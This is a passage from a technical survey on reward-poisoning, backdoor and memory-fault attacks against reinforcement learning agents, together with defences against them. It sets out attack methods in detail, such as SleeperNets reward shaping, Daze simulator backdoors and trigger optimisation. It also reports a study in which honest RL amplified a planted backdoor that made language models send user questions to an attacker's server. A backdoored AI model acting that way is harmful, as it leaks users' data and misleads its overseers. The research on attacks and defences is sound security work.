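Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, turned this idea into an exact test for linear Markov decision processes. In these, both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in a list of d features x(s,a). A table is the special case with one-hot features. (The one-weight illustration doesn't qualify, because its single feature can't describe the transitions.)

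The attacker poisons rewards over T episodes. A target policy is attackable if the attacker can make the agent follow it in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. To test this, one looks for false reward weights θ† that give the largest margin m under three conditions:

- Q†(s,π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s,a) + m for every other action a
- x(s,π†(s))·θ† = x(s,π†(s))·θ
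- ‖θ†‖ ≤ √d

The first two conditions apply only in states that the target policy can reach, and each step of an episode has its own weights. Under the second condition, the target actions keep their true rewards, so the attacker changes no rewards while the agent follows the target policy. The policy is attackable exactly when the largest m is positive. Otherwise, the amount of poisoning needed for a successful attack grows in proportion to T, even if the agent uses a standard algorithm with no defences.

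With a table, the attacker can lower the reward of any action except the target without affecting the target's reward, so only the limit on the size of the weights can block the attack. If features overlap, lowering another action's reward may also lower the target's.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks. To do this, they trained networks to describe each task with features that make it approximately linear. The attack targets included making HalfCheetah run backwards and making a car climb the wrong hill. For each prediction, they collected 100 learned descriptions and ran attacks for up to 20,000 episodes. The table shows how often the agent's behaviour matched the prediction.

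| Task | Predicted attackable, attack succeeded | Predicted robust, attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

Training is random, so different runs produced different features for the same task, some attackable and some robust. Robustness therefore depended on the learned features, and a designer can't assume that a task is safe because one set of features passed the test. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for the original environment, which is often not linear.

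An expressive network probably gets little protection of this kind. Adding a second weight to the one-weight illustration is enough to remove it. Suppose the reward is θ₁ for staying in A and θ₂ for moving in B. With θ₁ = −0.1 and θ₂ = 1.9, moving is worth 9 in A and 10 in B, while staying is worth 8 and 9. A deep network has many thousands of weights, and it needs this flexibility to learn complicated tasks. Shared weights may still slow an attack, because a false reward for one action can change the values of others in ways that don't suit the attacker. But experiments with deep agents don't suggest that this stops attackers in general. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) taught a range of target policies to several kinds of deep agent on limited attack budgets, without knowing the algorithm or the environment's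 dynamics.

### Small changes during learning

An agent that learns as it acts gives the attacker less control, because the attacker must alter each reward before seeing the later ones. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, analysed tabular Q-learning with an attacker who can add or subtract up to Δ from every reward. They proved that, whatever the attacker does, every table entry eventually stays within

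Δ/(1 − γ)

of its correct value. The result holds under the usual conditions for Q-learning to converge.

The proof compares the attacked table with two imaginary tables that undergo the same sequence of states and actions. One always receives a reward that is Δ too high, and the other a reward that is Δ too low. A tabular update averages the old value with a target, and a higher reward or next value can only raise the result. An attacked table that starts between the two imaginary ones therefore stays between them. An extra Δ at every step adds up to Δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Δ/(1 − γ), so the imaginary tables settle at Δ/(1 − γ) above and below the correct values. This argument fails for a network, where an update that raises one value can lower another through shared weights.

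If the best action leads the second best by at least g in every state, errors of less than g/2 can't change the policy. The attack therefore fails whenever

Δ < (1 − γ)g/2

In the two-state example g is 1, so an attacker limited to less than 0.05 per reward can't stop the agent from learning to stay. Another of their results guarantees that the attacker can succeed if allowed changes above (1 + γ)g/2, or 0.95. Raising the reward for moving and lowering the reward for staying by slightly more than 0.5 each is enough. Neither result shows whether smaller changes, down to 0.05, are enough.

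The safe limit on reward changes can be very low. Zhang and colleagues calculated it for a chain of five states, where each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal gives 1. The attacker wanted the agent to walk into the wall at the far end. Changes below 0.0069 could not make it do so, while changes above 0.132 were certain to be enough. In experiments, attacks with changes of up to 0.1 also succeeded.

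Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards that leave a large gap between good and bad actions. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would widen the gaps tenfold, but this helps only if the attacker can't make the false rewards ten times larger too.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack always makes the same change for a given state, action and next state. The attacker has to wait until the agent happens to visit the states where they want different behaviour. If the agent explores by occasionally taking random actions, the wait can grow exponentially with the number of states.

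An adaptive attacker reads the agent's current table of action values and leads the agent to the target states, where the attacker wants to change which action it chooses. Zhang and colleagues' method starts with the target state farthest from the starting point. It uses false rewards to make the agent travel there, then makes the target action's value the highest in that state's row of the table. It then moves on to the next target state while preserving the rows it has already changed. When there are few target states, the time the attack needs grows only polynomially with the size of the environment.

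On the five-state chain, a fixed attack with changes of up to 0.2 took an average of 9,430 steps to take effect, while an adaptive attack with changes of up to 1 took 30.4. Part of this difference is due to the adaptive attack's higher limit on changes. When changes were limited to 0.1 or less, adaptive attacks were no faster than fixed ones. When both attacks could make changes of up to 2, the fixed attack's time grew roughly exponentially as the chain grew from 3 to 12 states, while the adaptive attack's time grew linearly.

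A table that is easy to read also helps an attacker who gains access to it. The attacker can see exactly which entry still prevents the attack from succeeding and how large a false reward would change which of two actions ranks higher. Zhang and colleagues also applied the same framework to a deep Q-network, so hiding the values in a network's weights is not a complete defence.

### How one false reward spreads

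In this example, an agent always moves right through a corridor of four states, numbered 1 to 4, and every true reward is 0. All the values start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. In the first episode, the attacker adds a single false reward of 10 to the final move. The table shows the stored values after each episode.

| Episode | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
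| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.01 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 1.52 | 1.69 | 0.63 |

The error spreads back one state per episode because each update uses the stored value of the next state, a process called bootstrapping. Meanwhile, correct rewards reduce the error at state 4 toward 0, and the other values eventually fall to 0 as well. In a table, the false reward affects only states from which the agent can reach state 4.

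In a network, the same update can also change the value of an unconnected state through shared weights, and bootstrapping can then pass the error to any state that leads to that one. Corrections spread the same way. If the unconnected state's value moves 80% as far as state 4's, the false reward raises it by 4, and the next update at state 4 with a true reward lowers it by 2. Whether shared weights do lasting harm depends on whether later training includes enough uncorrupted experience from similar states. In a deep Q-network, it also depends on how often the algorithm draws the false reward from the replay buffer.

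When the agent can choose between actions, a false penalty may last longer than a false bonus. A bonus draws the agent to the action, so it soon discovers the true reward, whereas a penalty makes the agent avoid the action. With four actions and a 10% chance of acting at random, an agent tries a particular action that it wrongly considers bad on only 2.5% of its visits to that state. But a false penalty spreads less through bootstrapping. The update target uses the highest value in the next state, so lowering one action's value has little effect on the target if another action is almost as good.

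### Cheap attacks on deep agents

Lasting penalties let someone with very little knowledge attack a deep agent efficiently. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) assumed an attacker who observes only the current state, action and reward. This attacker doesn't know the learning algorithm or the environment's dynamics and can't store enough experience to learn them.

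The attacker draws a random policy before training begins. In the "action evasion" attack, the attacker penalises the agent whenever its action is close to the one the random policy would choose. This discourages some actions in every state, including the best action in some states. The "action inducing" attack instead penalises every action that is not close to the random policy's choice. In both cases the agent soon learns to avoid the penalties, so the attacker rarely has to intervene again, and attacking an agent that learns faster takes fewer interventions.

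Xu and colleagues tested both attacks on agents trained for 600,000 steps to control the Hopper robot. The table gives the return of the best policy found during training, averaged over ten runs, for different limits on the share of steps the attacker could corrupt. TD3, like SAC, is an actor-critic algorithm.

| Agent and attack | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, penalties at random times | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
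| TD3, action evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, action inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |
| SAC, penalties at random times | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |

Randomly timed penalties did little damage because they affected good and bad actions alike. Action evasion almost completely prevented both agents from learning once it could corrupt 2% of the steps (12,000 steps). The inducing attack did less damage at 2% than at 1%, probably because results varied widely between runs.

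These attacks corrupt few steps, but each change is large. The penalty on Hopper was 25, while a good policy earns about 4 per step. A designer who knew the normal range of rewards could clip such values. The Atari agent of Mnih and colleagues, for instance, replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1. Clipping limits the size of a false reward, but an attacker can still turn a good reward into a bad one. The attacks failed in some cases, including against one type of deep Q-network learning to land a spacecraft.

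The attack method does not require the agent to use a neural network. Xu and colleagues explain that their attacks exploit an agent's tendency to settle on a policy before sampling the environment enough, not the sensitivity of networks to small input changes. A tabular agent that explores too little has the same weakness. They did not test the attacks on tabular agents, so their results can't show which kind of agent is easier to poison.

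### Attacks guided by a critic

An attacker with more computing power can choose when to interfere and which changes to make. Sun and colleagues designed such an attack on agents that learn a policy directly. The attacker doesn't know how the environment works, but it sees each batch of experience before the agent trains on it and can alter the rewards, states or actions.

The attacker trains its own critic on the true experience, which gives that critic an advantage over the agent's, trained on the poisoned data. Before each update, the attacker predicts the policy the agent would learn from altered data and uses its critic to estimate how good that policy would be. It then adjusts the data by gradient descent to minimize the estimate.

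To decide when to attack, Sun and colleagues define the stability radius of an update as the smallest change to the data that would alter the resulting policy by more than a given amount. An update with a small radius is easy to influence. Calculating the radius exactly is impractical, so the attacker measures how far its best permitted change would shift the policy and attacks only if the shift is large compared with those at earlier updates.

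Experiments covered four learning algorithms and five tasks, from balancing a pole to controlling HalfCheetah. The attack lowered returns more than random changes, which sometimes helped the agent learn. Choosing the moment carefully was more effective than attacking at random moments in almost every case. The attack still worked, though less well, when the attacker had to train an imitation of the agent instead of reading its weights.

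The attacker predicts only the next update, so a change that seems harmful may lead the agent to useful experience later. An attacker could predict an update to a table more easily, by calculating the new entry exactly from the Q-learning formula. Knowing which updates are fragile would still help, because a single false reward matters most when two actions have almost equal values.

### Corrupted gradients in distributed training

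Large training runs often divide the work among many computers, called workers. Each worker plays its own episodes and sends a gradient, a list of proposed weight changes, to a central program that averages the gradients. An attacker who controls a worker can send a false gradient without tampering with rewards.

A plain average offers no protection against a malicious worker. If nine workers propose a change of 1 to some weight and the tenth proposes −99, the average is −9, and the weight moves in the wrong direction. The median is still 1. However, honest workers' proposals often differ in reinforcement learning because the workers visit different states. If their proposals range from −2 to 4 with an average of 1, an attacker can send −2 every time without standing out. This lowers the average to 0.7, a small error that can build up over thousands of updates.

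Taking the median of the workers' proposed updates can work badly for a table. If only one of ten workers visits a particular state, the other nine propose no change to its entries, so the median is 0. The central program would then discard both honest and false updates for rarely visited states. It could take the median only over workers that visited the state, but if only one did, there would be no other update to compare with its own. For a network, most workers propose changes to most weights, so the program has more updates to compare, but a false gradient that gets through can affect the values of every state.

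### Learning with corrupted rewards

The bound of Δ/(1 − γ) depends on limiting the size of every false reward. Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, instead limit how many rewards the attacker can change, and allow each change to be any size. They prove that corrupting even a small fraction of the rewards can then cause arbitrarily large errors in ordinary Q-learning.

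For example, suppose an action always gives a reward of 1, and the agent averages the 100 rewards it has recorded for that action. If the attacker replaces one of them with 10,001, the average rises to 101. If the action leaves the agent in the same state, its estimated value at γ = 0.9 rises from 10 to 1,010. One possible remedy is a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest 5% of rewards and would still be exactly 1 here.

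Maity and Mitra's algorithm keeps the history of rewards and uses a robust estimate of their mean in each update. Its convergence rate is close to the best known for Q-learning without an attack, except for an additional error proportional to the corrupted fraction of rewards. No method can remove this error entirely. For example, if an action gives a reward of 100 once in 100 tries and otherwise nothing, its true average is 1, but the trimmed mean, which discards extreme values, is 0. The agent can't tell from the history whether the large reward is genuine. The proof therefore assumes that the true rewards have a finite second moment (the average of their squares), which limits how widely they vary.

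This first version is synchronous, meaning every round provides a new sample for every state-action pair. That is possible in a simulator but not for an agent that must move from state to state. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) extends the guarantees to agents that update one entry at a time along their own path. It also includes a lower bound showing that the method is close to the best possible, and finds that uneven visits can increase the error due to corruption.

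Uneven visits matter because an attacker may concentrate on a single part of the table. In a run of a million steps, an attacker who can corrupt 1% of the rewards can change 10,000 of them. If the agent tries a crucial action only 8,000 times, the attacker can falsify every reward it receives there, and no way of averaging those rewards would recover the true value.

*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) also lets the attacker falsify the states the agent observes while learning. It uses the Huber contamination model, in which chance determines which samples the attacker may corrupt. The proposed algorithm divides the data into batches and robustly estimates the Bellman update from each one. The algorithm's largest error over all table entries matches that of ordinary Q-learning, plus a small term that grows with the fraction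 of corrupted samples. When only rewards are corrupted, no algorithm can achieve a better dependence on that fraction.

These guarantees only limit the error in the estimated values, so the agent can still choose the wrong action if two actions' values differ by less than twice the remaining error. They also rely on repeated samples of the same state-action pair. An agent that learns from camera images may never see exactly the same image twice, so it has no list of rewards for each image to trim. It has to pool rewards from similar images, and the network itself determines which images count as similar.

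The guarantees for deep agents are correspondingly weaker. Xu and colleagues describe a robust policy-gradient method from 2021 whose guarantee requires strong assumptions, such as linear Q-values and a finite set of actions. Its developers also tested it on ordinary deep agents, but with an attack that reverses the sign of rewards. Xu and colleagues found this attack much less damaging than the one they developed.

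## Backdoors planted during training

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the agent observes a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the agent performs about as well as an untampered agent, so tests on ordinary episodes don't reveal the backdoor. Reward poisoning usually does show in ordinary episodes, because the agent follows a worse policy all the time.

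### What makes a policy backdoored

Write τ(s) for the state s with the trigger added, a† for the action the attacker wants, π for a policy trained without interference and π̃ for the backdoored one. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, set the attacker two goals:

- without the trigger, the value of π̃ in each state s stays close to the value of π
- with the trigger, the probability π̃(a†|τ(s)) is close to 1

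In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) add that the untampered policy π should perform about as well with the trigger as without it. Otherwise the trigger would be an observation attack that works on any agent.

Many attackers plant backdoors by falsifying rewards only around the steps where a trigger appears. On a small share of training steps, the attacker adds the trigger pattern to the observation, then rewards the target action and penalises the others. The same scenes also occur without the trigger and with unaltered rewards. Only the trigger predicts the false rewards, so the policy learns to take the target action when the trigger appears.

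A linear example shows why this can work in scenes the attacker never poisoned. Suppose the agent computes

Q(s,a†) = w·x(s) + vz

where z is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Honest steps have z = 0, so they never change v, while rewarded steps with the trigger raise it. Once v is larger than the biggest gap between the best action and the target action, the agent takes the target action in every scene that contains the trigger.

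### The first attacks on Atari agents

Kiourti and colleagues planted backdoors in agents that learned six Atari games with an actor-critic algorithm. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the top left corner of the latest frame. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to make an agent take the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was visible.

The experiments included a weak attacker, who could change only states and rewards during training, and a strong one, who could also override the agent's actions. In a third version, the attacker rewarded random actions whenever the patch appeared. The table shows the average number of frames before the agent lost a life in Breakout.

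| Agent | Trigger present | Trigger absent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 723 | 613 |
| Strong attacker | 24 | 660 |
| Weak attacker | 26 | 621 |
| Random actions | 20 | 741 |

The ball takes about 20 frames to return to the paddle, so the backdoored agents typically lost a life within one or two returns.

Defences designed for image classifiers did poorly. One groups a network's activations and looks for a separate cluster of poisoned inputs, but there were too few poisoned inputs to form one. Another, Neural Cleanse, tries to reconstruct a small pattern that forces a particular output. It recovered something close to the trigger patch when the attacker had chosen a single target action, but failed when the trigger led to random actions.

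### A guarantee for the attacker

Fixed rewards of +1 and −1 do not always create a backdoor. Suppose γ is 0.9, and in a triggered state the target action leads to a state worth 0 while a better action leads to one worth 10. The target action is then worth 1 and the better one −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the agent ignores the trigger. A larger bonus would fix this case, but might lead the agent to take detours to collect more bonuses. Rathbun and colleagues constructed two small decision processes, one for each problem, in which fixed rewards fail however large they are.

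In a triggered state, the SleeperNets attack sets a false reward of 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, minus γV(s′), the discounted value of the next state. The subtraction cancels that value, so the target action is worth exactly 1 and all others are worth 0.

The attacker must also keep this change from affecting the value of the previous state. If the trigger lowers a state's value from 10 to 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the attacker adds 0.9 × (10 − 1) = 8.1 to the reward for the move that led there. That move then keeps its original value, so the agent has no reason to seek out the trigger or avoid it.

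Rathbun and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal in the altered problem exactly when it takes the target action in every triggered state and acts optimally in every normal state. The proof assumes that triggered states never occur naturally and treats them as additional states of the decision process. It does not depend on how the agent stores its values, so it applies to tables as well as networks.

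In practice, the attacker has to estimate V from the rewards in each finished episode, which requires access to the training machine. On six tasks, including driving, trading and Atari games, SleeperNets had a 100% success rate while poisoning less than 0.05% of the observations. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents' average returns were at least 96.5% of the unpoisoned agents' returns. A version of TrojDRL that did not change the agent's actions had success rates between 57.2% and 99.8%. The main weakness of SleeperNets is that its reward changes can be very large, so a victim who checks for unusual rewards might notice them.

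### Backdoors without false rewards

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without changing or even seeing the rewards. Their attack, Daze, hides in a simulator that the victim downloads. The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to the state. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator returns the same state without the trigger. Otherwise, it replaces the agent's next few actions with random ones. Random actions nearly always earn less, so the agent learns from the unaltered rewards to take the target action when the trigger appears.

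The table compares Daze with a version of SleeperNets adapted to continuous actions. All the agents used PPO, and all five tasks were simulated. In the first three, the agents control robots, and the trigger is a flag added to the end of the state. In the other two, agents with depth cameras steer a wheeled robot across an intersection and carry a ball to a table.

| Task | SleeperNets success | Daze success | Return after Daze, no trigger | Return of unpoisoned agent |
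|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3.3% | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 7.5% | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 0.0% | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 99.8% | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter | 74.5% | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |

SleeperNets failed on the first three tasks, which shows that a guarantee about optimal policies may not hold for the policy an agent actually learns. Rathbun and colleagues then moved the agents poisoned by Daze onto real robots. With the trigger in view, the wheeled robot accelerated into another robot, and the robot waiter turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball.

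### Choosing a trigger

Early attackers usually picked a trigger by hand. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) optimises when to start poisoning, which input to change and what value to give it. When the researchers poisoned a Hopper agent from the beginning of training, its normal performance stayed near zero, so their method delays poisoning until a statistical test finds no further improvement. It then selects an input by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each input contributes to the policy's output, averaged over combinations with the others, and uses the network's gradient to choose the value. With PPO agents, the attack's success rate was 99.9% on Acrobot, 98.3% on Hopper and 97.1% on Pendulum, while normal performance stayed near that of clean agents.

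A backdoor trigger can set individual numbers in the state, so it doesn't need an image. *Angel or Demon* (2026) covers 47 backdoor tasks with triggers of this kind. In one CartPole task, a reading of −4.8 for the cart's position makes the agent push right.

On a physical robot, the attacker may control only some of the sensors. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) attacked a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that navigates with a camera and a laser scanner. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor, which appeared in the camera image but did not change the laser readings. During training, the attacker used a diffusion model to generate many versions of the patch, varied their size and brightness, and inserted them at the 5% of steps where the outcome differed most from the critic's estimate.

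Each cell in the table shows how often the real robot reached its goal without the trigger, then how often the trigger produced the chosen behaviour. BadRL is an earlier attack that poisons only selected states.

| Attack | PPO agent | TRPO agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% / – | 93.4% / – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% / 34.5% | 82.5% / 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% / 57.0% | 88.2% / 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% / 21.3% | 87.9% / 11.9% |
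| Varied patches | 89.1% / 83.5% | 90.7% / 76.3% |

When a single fixed patch replaced the varied ones, the new attack's success rate on the PPO agent fell from 83.5% to 43.4%. A network can therefore learn to respond to a patch in many scenes, but it doesn't do so automatically. Poisoning 15% of steps instead of 5% raised the success rate to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal only 81.6% of the time without the trigger.

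Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can only poison data, but their algorithm also trains the policy directly towards the target behaviour on triggered images, which requires control over the training procedure. This extra control favours their attack in the comparison. The tests used only one type of robot, in an indoor space with stationary obstacles.

### How a table would hold a trigger

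All of these experiments used neural networks, so the following comparison with tables rests on reasoning rather than on measurements.

A table can respond to a trigger only if its state encoding includes the trigger. If a robot looks up its action by grid cell, a patch on the floor has no effect, because the robot reads the same row with or without it. (If a vision network works out the cell from a camera image, an attacker could plant the backdoor in that network. The table would then be clean, but the robot would read the wrong row.)

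Suppose a table covers 1,000 states with four actions each, and the designer adds one bit that can carry the trigger, doubling the table to 2,000 rows. In the linear example, a single weight v made the trigger work everywhere, but here each of the 1,000 triggered rows must favor the target action. If that action is already the best one in a quarter of the states, the attacker still has to give a wrong action the highest value in 750 rows.

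Training must also reach those rows. If the trigger appears in states chosen uniformly at random, reaching all 1,000 triggered rows takes about 7,500 poisoned steps on average. At TrojDRL's poisoning rate of 0.025%, that is about 30 million training steps. An attacker who can choose the states needs at least 1,000 poisoned steps, or 4 million training steps at the same rate. However, a backdoor does not have to work in every state, so if a wrong action is disastrous in only ten, altering those ten rows is enough.

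A good test of this argument is a state bit for a sensor the robot doesn't have. The bit is always 0 in normal use, so honest training never visits the 1,000 rows where it is 1, and they keep their initial zeros. An attacker can fill these rows with values that favour the target action. If the attacker also corrects the preceding rewards, as SleeperNets does, the rows for normal use can still converge to their correct values. The table then holds an almost perfect backdoor that tests in normal use would not find.

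Listing the table's rows would reveal the backdoor at once, because rows that should be empty would contain numbers. This would work even with twenty unused bits, which allow more than a billion possible rows, as long as the program stores only the rows that training has visited. In a network, the backdoor would be spread over the weights that connect the unused bit to the first layer and the weights after them. Clean training never changes the weights attached to an input that is always 0, so they keep their random starting values. An altered set would be hard to recognise by eye.

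The unused bit is dangerous even in a table trained without poisoning, because an attacker who sets it to 1 makes the agent act on a row that training never filled. This attack would not count as a backdoor under Kiourti and colleagues' condition, since it needs no poisoning, but it could do as much harm. The simplest remedy for both tables and networks is to remove the unused input. That isn't possible for a patch in a camera image, because the agent needs those pixels.

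The listing is less conclusive if the bit has a real use, such as reporting a wet floor, because the rows for wet floors should then contain values. The same action in all 1,000 of those rows would look suspicious, but ten altered rows would not stand out.

Binning can also block a trigger. In CartPole, an episode ends when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, so a position of −4.8 never occurs in normal play. A table that puts all far-left positions in one bin would not distinguish −4.8 from far-left positions that do occur. Any poisoned value stored for that bin would also affect normal play near the left edge, and unpoisoned experience there would gradually correct it.

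### Detecting unusual actions

A network has no such list of rows, so defenders look for signs of a backdoor in its behaviour. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, compare the agent's action probabilities with those in clean runs. If action k has probability pₖ now, and its probability in clean runs has mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ, the drift score is

½ Σ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²

The actual formula adds a tiny constant to σₖ to avoid division by zero. For example, suppose four actions each have a mean probability of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If every probability is one standard deviation from its mean, the score is 2. If a trigger raises one probability to 0.95 and the other three split the remaining 0.05 equally, the score is about 131.

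When the score stays above a threshold for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard starts replacing each of the agent's actions, with a probability of one half, with a reference action from clean runs. The table shows average Atari game scores under TrojDRL attacks. SHINE, a slower defence, reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent.

| Game | No trigger, no defence | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, BehaviorGuard | Trigger, SHINE |
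|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 | 571 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 783 | 952 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 | – |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 | 17.9 |

BehaviorGuard took 35 minutes, including 1,000 test episodes, compared with 6.75 hours for SHINE. It also did better than SHINE against attacks with less conspicuous rewards and against triggers spread over several steps.

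The reference actions depend only on the time step, not on the state of the game, so they should help only if episodes unfold in much the same way each time. This makes the recovery in Breakout surprising and may limit the method elsewhere. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on clean baselines, which may need recalibrating when conditions change, and that they have not tested it against attackers who deliberately keep the drift small.

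They also argue that a backdoor inevitably shifts the action probabilities even when no trigger is present. This may be true of the networks they tested, but the SleeperNets proof shows that a backdoored policy can be optimal in every normal state, so the shift isn't inevitable. In the table with the unused bit, the rows for normal use could be identical to those of a clean table, and the drift score would then be normal until the trigger appeared.

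### Searching for triggers

Some triggers are sequences of events, such as a particular series of moves by an opponent, rather than patterns in a single observation. A table could respond to such a sequence only if its states included the recent history. Adding the opponent's last four moves, with four options each, would expand a table from 1,000 rows to 256,000, with 1,000 rows for each possible sequence.

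*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) looks for these sequences with Monte Carlo tree search, the method KataGo uses to choose its moves. The search controls the opponent in a simulator and looks for actions that minimize the agent's return. It doesn't need the agent's weights. The table shows the share of 500 searches that found a working trigger within 1,000 episodes. The first two victims are simulated robots in a race, and the others control a mobile phone network. PolicyCleanse, an earlier method, trains an opponent to find triggers.

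| Victim | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network, trigger usually works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

After finding a trigger, Plan2Cleanse monitors the opponent for similar actions and, when it detects one, searches for a better response than the agent's own. This raised the Humanoid's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, above the 47.0% of a clean agent. For Ant, the win rate reached only 31.3%, compared with 40.3% for PolicyCleanse. Each replacement action for these robots required about 2,000 simulated steps.

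The method needs a reasonably accurate simulator and can miss rare triggers, so failing to find a trigger does not prove that an agent has no backdoor. If the attacker supplies the simulator, as in Daze, it might hide the trigger during the search.

A search for failures can't show whether anyone planted them. It has the same goal as training an adversarial policy, and KataGo's weakness with looped groups looks like a backdoor from the outside, although nobody planted it. Chen and colleagues ran their search on clean agents in every environment and found no triggers, but an agent with a natural weakness of this kind might well set off a false alarm. Whether the weakness was planted may not matter to a defender who only wants a safe agent.

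Other attackers write a backdoor directly into a network's weights or the software around it instead of poisoning its training. Theoretical results show limits on how reliably any test can detect a backdoor in a network.

### Honest training that strengthens a backdoor

The attacks above create a backdoor by tampering with reinforcement learning. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that reinforcement learning can also strengthen an existing backdoor when nobody tampers with the training. They studied the language models Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Developers usually train such models on example answers first, then use reinforcement learning to reward good answers.

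The attacker added examples to the first stage of training that showed the model sending the user's question to an outside server and using the reply. After this stage, the models contacted the server in at most 0.2% of their answers. They then went through reinforcement learning with clean data and honest rewards. Because the attacker's server gave correct answers, the few responses that used it tended to earn more reward than the models' own attempts, and reinforcement learning made such responses more common. By the end, the models contacted the server on 40% to 98% of training questions and on 13% to 30% of questions from datasets they had not trained on.

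The change can be sudden. Qwen3-8B never contacted the server in the first 144 training steps, but did so almost every time by step 300. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It can't reinforce a behaviour until the model happens to produce it, but each success then makes the next more likely. For example, if 0.1% of answers showed the behaviour and each step had 64 answers, it would appear about once every 16 steps.

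The backdoor can also depend on a trigger. Qwen3-8B was trained on poisoned examples that contacted the server only after a certain instruction for multiple-choice questions. It then contacted the server on about 30% of new questions with that instruction and on none without it. An automated auditor checked the training transcripts for server calls, but only one of its 22 alarms was correct.

Amplification failed in a second version of Qwen3-8B trained on a smaller share of poisoned examples. It also requires the server to stay reachable during training and the planted behaviour to earn more reward than the alternatives. Lai and colleagues, who tested only two models, expect training to suppress planted behaviour that lowers the reward.

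This last condition separates the language models from the Atari agents. Contacting the server helped the models answer correctly, while a backdoored Breakout agent that obeys the patch loses the game. The Atari attacker therefore has to falsify rewards to make the target action look good. If the patch appeared during later training with honest rewards, the agent would probably learn to ignore it. But the patch doesn't occur in normal play, so such training may leave the backdoor largely intact without strengthening it. The language-model attacker instead needs a trigger phrase common enough in the training questions for honest rewards to reinforce the response.

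## Attacks on stored values, weights and internal activations

An attacker who can reach an agent's memory doesn't need to influence its training. Changing a stored number, whether a table entry or a network weight, affects every later decision that uses it until training overwrites it. Changing an activation normally affects only one decision. An attacker can also read the activations without changing them to find where the agent is weak. Hardware faults test the belief that damage to a table stays local, because they can corrupt its stored numbers.

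### Errors that fade and errors that last

Slooff and colleagues found that briefly disturbing the power supply during a table update could leave the entry too high or too low. Other disturbances changed only the agent's choice of action. Of 37 glitch settings they examined closely, nine made the agent move up in at least 92% of the runs that didn't crash the device.

An ordinary numerical error in a table fades as the agent keeps learning. The Q-learning update can be rearranged as

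Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′,a′))

so each update keeps only a fraction 1 − α of the old value. With α = 0.7, an error of 10 shrinks to 3 after one update of that entry and to 0.9 after two.

Some glitches left values that are not ordinary numbers. The floating-point format that computers normally use for decimals includes positive and negative infinity and NaN ("not a number"), the result of undefined calculations such as ∞ − ∞. Any fraction of infinity is still infinity, and any sum that includes NaN is NaN, so ordinary learning doesn't repair these entries. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a greedy agent usually passes over an action valued at NaN. But if its code starts the comparison from that action, no other action can replace it, and the agent chooses it every time.

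### One infinite entry in a traffic controller

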